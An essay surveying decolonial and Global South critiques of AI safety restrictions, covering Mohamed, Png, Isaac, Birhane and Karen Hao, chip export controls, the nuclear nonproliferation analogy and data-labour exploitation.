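# Decolonial and Global South critics on AI safety and restricted access to AI

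## Coloniality and the limits placed on access to AI

Decolonial criticism of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the claim that rich countries build, sell and govern the technology along lines of power that colonial rule established. Most of this writing concerns data, low-paid labelling work and who writes the rules. In the 2020s, companies and governments became open to the same criticism when they began restricting most people's access to some AI systems, and to the chips that run them, on the ground that wider access would be dangerous. Most of those companies are American, and the US government has gone further than any other in restricting access. Nearly everyone in the poorer, formerly colonised countries is denied this access, and some of them ask whether the restrictions protect them or shut them out.

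The main critics are four scholars and a journalist. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, brought colonial history to an audience of AI researchers. Mohamed, a machine-learning researcher, and Isaac, who studies the ethics of AI, both worked at the time for DeepMind, an AI company in London. Png studied AI governance at the Oxford Internet Institute. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who runs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, has written on the algorithmic colonisation of Africa. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao, a journalist who covered AI for MIT Technology Review, likens the leading AI companies to empires.

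### Colonialism and what outlasts it

Colonialism, in the ordinary sense, is rule by one people over another's land. The rulers seize territory, exploit labour and nature, and directly control social institutions, as Britain did in Kenya until 1963. Coloniality is the pattern of power between coloniser and colonised that persists after such rule ends. For example, Kenyan universities still teach in English, a practice that the novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, himself Kenyan, argued against for decades.

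The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano gave "coloniality" its present meaning. In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (2007), he argued that colonialism had collapsed as a formal political order almost everywhere, but that the people Europeans had classed as inferior "races" still made up most of the world's exploited. Mohamed and colleagues summarise his account of coloniality as control over four areas of life: authority, economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge (including how people come to see themselves).

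Of the areas Quijano discusses, knowledge is the most relevant to AI access. In his account, the colonisers suppressed local ways of knowing but took what was useful from them, for instance in mining and agriculture. They first kept their own learning far out of reach of the people they ruled, and later taught it "in a partial and selective way" to draw some of them into the colonisers' institutions. This can be compared to a company keeping its strongest model for chosen partners, although Quijano was writing about belief, language and art, and did not discuss knowledge that could kill people if it spread.

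Decolonial writers also use the terms "metropole" and "periphery" from the study of empires. A metropole is a centre that sets the rules, and a periphery is a place that is subject to them and has less power. Under colonial rule, people in Lagos lived under laws made in London, where they had no vote. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that today's technology corporations could be metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery, so the division can exist within a rich country. They also warn that careless use of these terms reduces people's lives to "West and the rest".

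Quijano calls coloniality "the most general form of domination in the world today", a concept so broad that it fits almost any inequality. Calling a particular restriction colonial therefore requires more evidence than the fact that rich countries have something poor ones lack. A critic could show that access is divided along old colonial lines, or that those excluded had no part in deciding who gets it.

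### What "Global South" covers

The outsiders are usually called the Global South. *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025) gives the traditional list from the UN's trade and development body: Africa; Latin America and the Caribbean; the Middle East and Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea; and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. The list groups China and Singapore with much poorer countries such as Chad. The American activist Carl Oglesby used the phrase in 1969 to criticize the Vietnam War. It spread from the 1980s, after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a boundary between rich and poor countries, and many people now prefer it to "Third World".

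In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) keeps the label "Global South" because it helps people in very different places unite around shared goals. But Png acknowledges that the label hides differences of regime, wealth and interest between countries, as well as poor and subjugated people in rich countries and rich elites in poor ones. Opinion on AI within the South ranges from hope of skipping stages of development to fear of a new data colonialism. China fits the label especially badly. Png notes that observers describe its digital investments abroad as anything from neocolonialism to a real alternative to Western domination.

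Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 people who work on AI ethics and global politics, and heard similar complaints about the label "Global South". Interviewees objected that it lumps countries together and implies that they lag in innovation and regulation, that their people are technologically illiterate, and that technology flows only from centre to periphery. Many used it anyway, because American funding and research structures reward it. Fifteen of the 20 held doctorates and all spoke English, so the study is better evidence of unease among specialists than of what other people in countries given that label think.

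"Global South" is a crude category, which matters in practice for access to AI. A government with its own chip industry and one that rents all its computing from abroad lose different things under the same export control, so there is no reason to expect them to share one "Southern" view of it.

### How companies and states restrict access

Safety-motivated restriction takes several forms, some of them decisions by companies and others acts of state.

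- Staged release: a developer publishes a weaker version first and the full one later. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the smallest version in February and the largest in November.
- Access for vetted users only: in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work, an episode that the Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha examines in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026).
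- Closed weights: a developer keeps a model's trained parameters on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so that users can send it questions but cannot copy or alter it.
- Chip export controls: one of the Biden administration's last acts was the "AI diffusion rule", a set of limits on exports of advanced chips, which its successor withdrew two days before it was to take effect, as NIPP (2026), the US National Institute for Public Policy, recounts.
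- Model export controls: in June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier models, as Zeeshan Ahmad describes in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026).

Safety is seldom the only motive for restricting access to AI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describe the diffusion rule as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries. Only the first aim has much to do with preventing a catastrophe.

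Nugraha's complaint about the Mythos case is that those outside the circle of partners cannot use the model and also learn late what such models can do, even though their banks, power grids and identity systems may be less able to withstand the shock. They also have little say in what counts as harm or where the thresholds are set. Nugraha asks for early warning, limited testing partnerships and pooled expertise among Southern states, all of which are compatible with keeping a dangerous model closed.

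### The nuclear bargain

AI nonproliferation is a policy of limiting dangerous AI capabilities to a few actors, and its advocates model it on the control of nuclear weapons. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the governments with fissionable material give part of it to an international agency, which would use it in medicine and agriculture and to supply electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world".

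The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) of 1968 set out the full bargain. States with nuclear weapons agree not to pass them on (Article I), and the others agree not to acquire them (Article II) and to accept international inspection of their nuclear activities (Article III). In return, all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and may take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of related equipment and knowledge (Article IV). All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI).

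The argument for such a deal is partly arithmetic. Suppose each state with the weapon has a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a given decade, by war, accident or theft, independently of the others. With $n$ such states, the chance of at least one catastrophe is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 per cent, five holders produce a risk of about 5 per cent and fifty produce just under 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the risk rises with the number of holders for any $p$ between 0 and 1. A large nuclear war would also harm people in countries that never had a bomb or a say, so a state can gain from the deal even if the terms favour others.

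The great powers did not simply impose the idea, since Latin American governments agreed on their own nuclear-free zone in 1967, a year before the treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in the journal Risk Analysis, credits the nonproliferation regime with limiting nuclear weapons to nine states. No experiment can settle how much of that is due to the treaty and how much to alliances, cost and lack of interest.

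The weak point in the arithmetic is that it treats $p$ as fixed, whoever the holders are. If belonging to a small group makes holders more willing to threaten outsiders or race one another, having fewer holders may not reduce the danger.

Critics have long said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is discriminatory, and judged by its text alone, it is. Article IX permanently limits the nuclear-weapon states to those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article III requires only the other members to accept inspections. India has never joined and has long called the arrangement nuclear apartheid.

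The conduct of the five nuclear states makes it hard to argue that the inequality was meant to shrink, even though Article VI commits them to work towards disarmament. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran, but Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The deleted text included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle any state to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa, with Ireland and New Zealand, complained that the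 nuclear states had shown less flexibility than the rest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told reporters that the nuclear states were wrong to assume others would keep their commitments without disarmament in return.

### The same bargain for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, is the best-known plan for AI nonproliferation. It proposes that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Every sale would need a licence, inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer said, and a chip that crossed a forbidden border could disable itself. Developers would guard the weights of dangerous models and would not publish any that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The paper's reason is that publication can't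 be undone once thousands of people have copied the weights, whereas governments can tighten chip rules later.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deny access to "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and "small pariah states". They think it implausible to protect model weights from a superpower's spies and do not propose to try. Among states, the restrictions would therefore apply to small ones, and a decolonial critic will want to know who decides which small states are pariahs. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves use colonial history to warn that a country with sole possession of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything, might overwhelm the others as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. Their safeguard against that is the threat of sabotage between rival powers, which offers little protection to states too weak to make such a threat.

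*Chips for Peace*, by Cullen O'Keefe (2024), a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own most capable AI, share its benefits widely, and deny chips, cloud computing and risky model weights to states that stay outside the arrangement. Like the nuclear non-proliferation deal, the proposal pairs restrictions with shared benefits. These might be subsidised use of models, help in adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe concedes that some in the Global South "understandably feel" that earlier sharing schemes fell short, and wants recipient states "in the driver's seat" when members draft the terms. But the sharing must also be "robust to their defection", meaning that a state that leaves should not keep the chips or the weights.

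Ahmad objects to that condition. In the July 2026 essay, Ahmad argues that the United States "leased" its nuclear expertise rather than sharing it, and kept the right to withdraw it. The evidence is that American laws cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme. Ahmad sees the same arrangement in AI. The United States invites countries to build "sovereign" AI on American chips and models, under American export rules, and can change the terms by memo. It also took 15 per cent of Nvidia's and AMD's sales in China as the price of a licence, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the chips are too dangerous to sell. Ahmad compares this with China's offer of a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, with 29 founding members, and of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

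The historical comparison is weak because Pakistan never joined the NPT and did build the bomb, so the sanctions fell on a state that had refused the treaty's terms. A country that signed, complied and was still cut off would be a better example. The June 2026 order also didn't divide former colonial powers from former colonies, since it covered foreign nationals, including British and French users. The point about dependence still holds. A university that builds its research on a model it can lose overnight has a problem whatever the motive behind the order, and a university with less money has fewer ways to work around it.

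The nuclear model may also not suit AI at all. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. That was true of uranium enrichment, but it is much less true of chips, which are smuggled on a large scale. Rival producers are also emerging, and software needs less computing each year, so controls do little more than delay access. For someone worried about an engineered pandemic, that delay may be well worth having. But countries denied AI would lose more than countries denied nuclear technology did. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can do without it. AI's main uses are civilian and reach into almost every trade, so the promise of peaceful access, which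 was one clause among several in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have to be central to an AI agreement.

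## Mohamed, Png, Isaac and Birhane on who defines safety

An agreement that trades access for restraint needs someone to decide which uses of AI are dangerous. Mohamed, Png, Isaac and Birhane have written much more about who makes that decision than about access, and they identify more dangers than most plans for AI nonproliferation do.

### Three kinds of harm

Mohamed and colleagues sort the harms of AI into algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession, and give five "sites" where they see colonial patterns continuing.

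Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems help keep one social group below another. These systems include the decision software that governments and companies use in policing, welfare and identity checks, such as India's Aadhaar identity scheme. The harm can arise without anyone intending it. For example, American hospitals chose patients for extra care with a program that used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the program missed many Black patients who needed the care.

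Algorithmic exploitation occurs when companies take unfair advantage of people who are already disadvantaged. It happens in the low-paid work of labelling training data, much of it done in former colonies, and in beta-testing, the trial of unfinished software on real users. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried out its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection law was weaker there than in Britain. Mohamed and colleagues call this "ethics dumping", the export of practices that would be unacceptable at home. They write that the firm meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. The dates fit Nigeria better than Kenya, because the firm had already worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign before Kenya voted.

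Algorithmic dispossession is the concentration of power, assets or rights in a few hands through policy. Critics see it in AI governance and international development. In development, they object that donors arrive with a finished technology and a paternalistic attitude, and they propose designing systems with the communities that will use them.

### Who writes the rules

The governance site is the most relevant to restricted access. Mohamed and colleagues begin with a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines, which found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented in the debate. Countries adopt guidelines written elsewhere, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or copy another government's rules, whether or not these suit their needs. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had predicted that most developing countries would become economically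 dependent on China or the United States, whichever supplied their AI software. Such dependence would make it hard for a country to write its own rules.

Their main example of resistance is the refusal of India, Indonesia and South Africa to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows from the 2019 G20 summit in Japan. The three countries felt it did not reflect their interests and priorities. This is good evidence that the text suited some countries better than others, but weaker evidence of exclusion. All three belong to the G20 and could refuse, whereas no other African state was a member at the time. Export controls leave less room for refusal, since they bind buyers who never agreed to them.

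Png reports that Europe and North America accounted for 58 per cent of AI policy and governance frameworks and Africa for 1.4 per cent. The figures come from an inventory by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, as it stood in January 2021. They are old, they include documents that nobody follows as well as ones that matter, and a European group may have missed African ones. But missed documents would not explain so wide a gap. Even if the inventory had missed four out of every five African documents and none from elsewhere, Africa's true share would have been under 7 per cent, while the continent has about a sixth of the world's people.

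Adding more African documents or delegates might change little. Png uses "paradox of participation", a term from development studies, for cases where an institution includes outsiders, even in fair proportion, but the same people still control the money, the agenda and the decisions.

Something similar happened to Birhane in July 2025 at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. She had sent in her slides a week before her keynote. In *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (2025), Birhane writes that two hours before the talk the organisers told her to change it or withdraw. She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes", but insisted on keeping a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes". She told Goudarzi in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI for good, with caveats*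 (2025), that the slide carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers first refused to allow the slide, then gave way.

When the online magazine Coda published a shorter version of Birhane's account, the ITU replied that all speakers were welcome to share personal views, but it did not deny having demanded cuts. By Birhane's count, 37 of the summit's 82 main-stage speakers came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society. The dispute was about naming companies and a war, and had little to do with North and South. It still fits the paradox, because the organisers invited a critic to speak and then negotiated over what she could say.

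Png proposes three roles for people and governments of the Global South. The first is to challenge rules that exclude them, as they have long done in trade and patent law. The second is to serve as experts on what counts as harm, since they live with the results. The third is to offer other ways of governing: shared decision-making inside existing bodies, coalitions of Southern states such as the Group of 77, and local projects that build alternatives or refuse a technology.

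Png acknowledges that Southern governments and their citizens often want different things, which complicates the plan. When Kenya's government built a national digital identity system, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission sued the government for violating privacy and equality. Giving Kenya's government a seat in global AI talks would not necessarily have helped these groups.

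Later in the paper, Png asks why well-intentioned governing bodies reproduce old inequalities. Png draws on legal scholars such as Antony Anghie, who argue that international law took shape under European empires and still carries their assumptions. Png therefore prefers standards that countries can compare with one another over a single universal standard, and wants global rules to draw on African, Chinese, Hindu and Muslim legal traditions as well as Western ones. Png also objects to the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution", popular at summits, because it leaves out how much the first one relied on colonial labour and resources. This history is plausible, but Png does not trace any particular AI rule back to a colonial one, so it is hard to tell how much the history explains.

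### What counts as safety

Mohamed and colleagues discuss safety in two short passages. The first is about the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others drew up at a conference in California in 2017. Mohamed and colleagues say the principles focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They call both "critical issues", but object that the principles overlook the people who get hurt first, who in matters of peace and security are those in the conflict zones of developing countries. They add that the principles don't distinguish technical safety (whether a system does what its designers intend) from social safety (whether people are safe from harm where it is used). Their description of the principles is a little harsh, since under two of the 23, AI's benefits should be shared widely, but neither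 of those two covers who should decide what is dangerous.

The second passage takes up the "specification problem", a standard topic in technical safety, in which a system's behaviour differs from what people wanted. Mohamed and colleagues ask whose wishes count as the specification, and who has the power to write them down. For example, the hospital program could predict costs accurately and still do harm because someone had chosen cost as the measure of need, so better engineering towards the same target would not have helped. Mohamed and colleagues ask researchers to discuss social safety alongside technical safety, and never suggest that it should replace technical safety.

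Png also adds dangers to the list without removing any. Png writes that debate in the North covers runaway AI, autonomous weapons, threats to democracy and bias, and that Southern debate adds the ownership of cables and data centres, patents, mining, electronic waste, the treatment of data workers and the testing of products on poorly protected people. All of these can do serious harm, but a government with a small staff has to rank them, and Png doesn't say how.

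Local knowledge also matters more for some dangers than for others. Png's best example is privacy. South Africa's Smart ID card reminds some citizens of the register the apartheid government used to sort people by race, and a designer in California could easily miss that association. A virus engineered with an AI's help would kill people in both Cape Town and California, and nobody needs to know local history to see that harm. South Africans would still know best how well their hospitals could cope, and how much useful AI they would give up for a lower risk.

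Birhane's warnings are mostly about harms that have already begun. In February 2026 she told an Irish parliamentary committee that generative AI is a "major threat" to truth and democratic processes, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Generative AI poses major threat to democracy*. Her example was a fake video in which Catherine Connolly, then a candidate for president, appeared to withdraw from the election. Tens of thousands of people watched it on Facebook before Meta took it down. In the interview with Goudarzi, she complained that a toaster has to pass strict tests before it goes on sale, while AI companies ask the public to trust them.

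In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane responds to the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and criticizes the habit of discussing AI as "opportunities and risks". She argues that this framing makes AI's builders look like the source of progress and those who find its faults look like an obstacle, and that it assumes the technology is good unless someone proves otherwise. Before India's AI summit in February 2026, she said in an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, that governments should demand evidence for the claimed benefits too. She found it "scary" that some African governments accept the promise that AI will let the continent "leapfrog" into prosperity.

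Birhane cites a welfare algorithm called Smart Check as evidence that careful design is not enough. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she told the Geneva summit that Amsterdam's officials "did everything right". They left out names, ages, nationalities and area codes, scored applicants on only 15 criteria, and invited outside criticism. The city still had to halt the project. She concludes that an algorithm cannot solve a problem that is social at root. One failure can't establish that, and the case also supports her toaster argument, since officials who test a system openly can stop it.

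None of these essays, talks and interviews mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. They don't show whether Birhane thinks the risk is real.

### What follows for restriction

*Decolonial AI* does not discuss withholding models. It appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was almost the only example, so applying its arguments to today's restrictions is an inference, and they can support either side. Mohamed and colleagues want communities to share in the "ownership of advanced technologies" and to be able to contest and reverse their use, which counts against a few American companies deciding alone. But their objection to ethics dumping is that people in poor countries get unfinished technology too early. By that standard, a company that withholds a dangerous model until banks and power grids can defend themselves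 behaves better than Cambridge Analytica did.

Png comes closest to discussing restricted access to AI when arguing that high patent licence fees keep technology from reaching the Global South and from being adapted to local conditions. The same reasoning could apply to closed model weights. But patents exist to protect income, and Png does not say whether the objection would hold for restrictions meant to prevent a catastrophe.

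Birhane does not directly address restricted access to frontier models in these works either. The closest she comes to a position is signing Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, along with more than 1,800 others. The signatories call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight, proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm. They also acknowledge that people can misuse open models and that they disagree among themselves about how developers should release them. Signing the statement commits Birhane to openness in general but not to the release of any particular model's weights.

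Birhane's research shows why she values openness. She audited LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, two public collections of captioned images for training image generators, and found hateful content in them, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*. Nobody outside a company could have done that with a secret dataset. The Paris essay treats open access as a precondition for independent audits. Auditors need to see the data and test the model, but a company can arrange that without letting everyone download the weights. Supervised access for auditors in Nairobi or Dublin would meet much of the need for scrutiny, though it would not help anyone who wants communities to own the technology.

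Birhane also favours restrictions, some of them severe. In the Geneva talk, she called for states to regulate cloud computing as "dual use", the legal category for goods with both civilian and military uses, whose export many governments already control. She was targeting companies that supply governments she accuses of war crimes. She told Goudarzi that "larger, bigger scale general AI has to go", to make way for small models that communities control. In the Paris essay, she rejects giving universities and civil society more computing power to copy what the companies do.

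Citing Birhane in support of wider access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would therefore be a mistake, because she would rather companies stopped building such models. Most of her proposals would constrain the company itself, whereas safety-motivated restriction lets the company build a powerful system and then limits who may use it.

### Whether "colonial" adds anything to "monopoly"

Birhane made her fullest case for the colonial comparison in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020). She argues that colonialism was once led by governments using force and is now led by corporations, which control people through the digital systems they depend on, though she grants that the line between state and company is "fuzzy". In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it would map the population of most of Africa from satellite images. Birhane argues that the company gave itself the authority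 to say what counts as knowledge about Africans, and justified this with talk of humanitarian aid that recalled colonial rhetoric.

Birhane argues on economic grounds that imported systems hold back local ones. Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses, and its own programmers mostly write add-ons for foreign packages. The British company Vodafone held 40 per cent of Safaricom, Kenya's main mobile-money firm, which made a $620 million profit in 2019 and paid it out to investors. Birhane says she rejects a business model, not AI itself, and she praises a Kenyan team's program for spotting disease in cassava plants.

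A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still find the word "colonial" unnecessary. The Nigerian figure, which comes from an advocacy group's web page, shows dependence, but a country that came late to software would probably depend on imports even if it had never been colonised. Safaricom is a dominant firm with foreign shareholders, and Kenya's own government held another 35 per cent. Birhane often writes "monopoly". In her Paris essay she writes of "oligopolies" and "techno-feudalism" but never of colonialism, and this does not weaken her argument.

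Colonial history explains who suffers from Kenya's identity system, and why, in a way that monopoly and dependence do not. Birhane warned that the system would shut out minorities who had long struggled to get the birth certificates and identity cards they needed to enrol. One such minority is the Nubians, whose ancestors Britain brought from Sudan as soldiers and left in Kenya without a clear legal status. A second supplier would end a monopoly and a local supplier would end dependence, but with either one the Nubians would still have needed the papers they lacked.

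The comparison is much weaker where nobody can point to a link of that kind. Mohamed and colleagues give a similar warning about their own theory, cautioning against grand historical narratives of injustice and against "speaking for the oppressed". They recommend combining decolonial theory with other methods, including economic analysis. The warning about speaking for the oppressed applies to them too, since two of the three worked for a technology company of the kind they describe as a possible metropole.

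"Dependence", "monopoly" and "colonial" describe different aspects of restricted access to models. Suppose a hospital in Lagos loses a model it relies on because of an American order. Dependence explains most of the damage. Monopoly explains why the hospital has no other supplier, but not why the order was issued, since the company loses a customer by it. Calling the order colonial raises the question of who had the authority to decide which risks Nigerians should run. If a second American company offered the hospital an equally good model the next day, the patients would be fine, but Nigeria would still have no more say in that decision than before.

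## Karen Hao on safety claims and corporate control

Karen Hao argues that AI companies already decide which risks much of the world will face, and that their warnings about dangerous AI help them keep that power. She came to this view after years of reporting on people, mostly far from Silicon Valley, whose work, data and water the companies use.

### The "AI Colonialism" series

In April 2022 MIT Technology Review published Hao's four-part series on "AI colonialism". She reported it with Heidi Swart in South Africa, the Venezuelan journalist Andrea Paola Hernández, and Nadine Freischlad in Indonesia, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Technologies Fueling Modern Colonialism?* (2022). In her introduction, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, Hao writes that saying the industry repeats colonial violence today "would diminish the depth of past traumas",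 since AI companies neither conquer land nor keep slaves. She argues that they enrich the powerful by taking data and cheap labour from communities that empires had already made poor.

The link to that past is closest in South Africa. The Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022) describes Vumacam, a company with more than 6,600 cameras, most of them in Johannesburg. Security firms rent the feeds, and software tracks number plates and flags unusual behaviour. In one control room it had flagged a man for running and a woman for texting in a hall. Mostly white people can afford the service, which puts mostly Black people under surveillance without their say. Michael Kwet, a visiting fellow at Yale, compares the cameras to the passbooks that apartheid governments made Black people carry. Vumacam says such claims deliberately mislead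 the public. Violent crime is an obvious cause of the demand for cameras, with 165,000 cases reported to the police in the last three months of 2021. Vumacam buys its hardware from China and Sweden but is itself South African, so the racial divide here is within one country.

MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) is about Venezuelans who took up data labelling when their economy collapsed. By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 had joined two labelling platforms and made up three-quarters of the workforce on each. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who had trained as an oil and gas engineer, moved to Colombia in 2019 and for a time averaged $70 a week working full time on the platform Appen. Later she made $6 to $8 in some weeks and stayed by her computer because other workers would take any better task within seconds. Scale AI, the company of Alexandr Wang, who later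 co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, recruited Venezuelans with offers of minimum hourly pay and bonuses. It then stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week, cut the bonuses and closed the programme in April 2021. Many workers say they never got their last payment, while Scale says its records show none outstanding.

AI companies did not cause Venezuela's crisis, and the article acknowledges that the work was a lifeline. But the workers had little power to bargain. Hao told Adams (2022), in *Will the future of AI repeat past injustices?*, that a researcher had warned that the company would "move to the next poor population" if Venezuelans resisted.

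Drivers in Jakarta did better because they could meet. The Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022) describes motorcycle drivers for the ride-hailing firm Gojek gathering at roadside stalls, where they swap tips and organise. One driver's daily earnings had fallen from about $50 in 2016 to $21 at most. Drivers got Gojek to pass some parking fees on to customers, and when one association threatened to strike during the 2018 Asian Games, the transport ministry agreed to recognise motorbike taxis in law. These gains were limited. Platforms still class drivers as partners, with no minimum wage, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI worsens the burden for Indonesia's female gig workers* (2026). An Indonesian founded Gojek, and the label "colonial" explains the drivers' situation less well than the ordinary power of a large employer over people with few other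 job options.

### AI under local control

The last part of the series, the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), describes an AI project that Hao admires. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in northern New Zealand, wanted to transcribe interviews with elderly native speakers, but too few people knew the language well enough to do it by hand. So the station offered a prize to the community group that sent in the most recordings of set sentences read aloud. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source Mozilla model, which then recognised spoken Māori with 86 per cent accuracy.

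The speakers still own their recordings. Te Hiku wrote a licence that lets outsiders use the data only if they respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to, and pass any benefits back. By 2022 no other organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) reports that Te Hiku launched a Māori-language AI tool in 2024.

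Te Hiku restricts access too, and has stopped working with data scientists who only wanted its data. Hao likes that the people who supplied the data decided the terms. But the project also depended on Mozilla giving its model away. A ban on all open models would have stopped the project, but a ban on models that can help design a weapon would not have affected a speech recogniser.

### Why Hao calls the companies empires

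*Empire of AI* (2025) extends the argument from the industry to single companies, above all OpenAI. Hao gave Kuo, in *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, five features that she thinks they share with empires:

- They claim resources that are not theirs, such as the personal data of billions of people who never agreed to its use in AI.
- They exploit labour. They pay content moderators very little, and OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Hao takes as a plan to replace workers.
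- They control knowledge, because so many AI researchers now work for them and not for universities.
- They claim to be the good empire that must beat an evil one, often China.
- They claim a civilising mission to bring progress to everyone.

The list leaves out government, which is what most people mean by empire. OpenAI cannot tax or imprison anyone. In an interview with Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*, Hao answers with the example of the East India Company, which came to India to trade, turned economic leverage into political leverage, and ended up ruling the subcontinent with the British crown's backing. This example shows that a company can become a government, but the East India Company had an army, and no AI company has one.

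Reviewers have mostly praised the reporting. Tim Wu, a law professor, called the book "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley" in the New York Times. Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, finds the imperial thesis compelling but says that office intrigue often pushes it into the background. Deck also notes that Google, Meta and Amazon were seeking users in every country long before OpenAI existed.

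One of the book's labour stories is also about safety. Mophat Okinyi, a contractor in Nairobi, had to review 15,000 pieces of sexual text a month, some of it describing child abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. He earned less than $13 a day. He became depressed, and his wife left him. Hao recalls that when she first reported on this work, OpenAI replied that the work was necessary for its mission to benefit humanity. The filter did protect users, but better pay and proper psychological care would have made the work less damaging to Okinyi without giving up that protection.

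### Boomers and doomers

Hao criticizes AI safety claims on the grounds that fear of AI, like enthusiasm for it, leads a few developers to keep the technology to themselves. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she distinguishes "boomers", who think AGI will bring utopia, from "doomers", who think it will destroy humanity. She says both groups believe AGI is possible and coming soon, and therefore "conclude that they need to be the ones to control the technology".

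Hao calls the two camps quasi-religious because, when she asked members how AGI would lead to either outcome, they could not give coherent answers. One boomer was not sure how AGI would help people who have no food. He thought it could help the middle class through cash payouts, but Hao asks what institution would pay them. The doomers she met reasoned that the brain is a kind of computer, so enough data and computing power will reproduce human intelligence. They argued that digital minds could then share everything they learned, surpass humans and come to rule them, since no species has ever ruled a superior one.

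The doomers' argument is speculative, and its last step relies on a loose analogy. But unlike the tenets of a creed, each step can be disputed with evidence. The argument also doesn't have to be complete to justify caution, since even a 5 per cent chance that it is right would justify a good deal. Hao was speaking in 2025, and events in 2026 made some of these dangers look less theoretical.

OpenAI's early releases give her theory mixed support. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025) recounts that the company released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, and gave selected news outlets a limited demonstration. By 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). The fear was exaggerated, but it may still have been sincere. Events in 2025 fit Hao's suspicions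 better. OpenAI, by then selling its models to the public, described its caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion, and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history.

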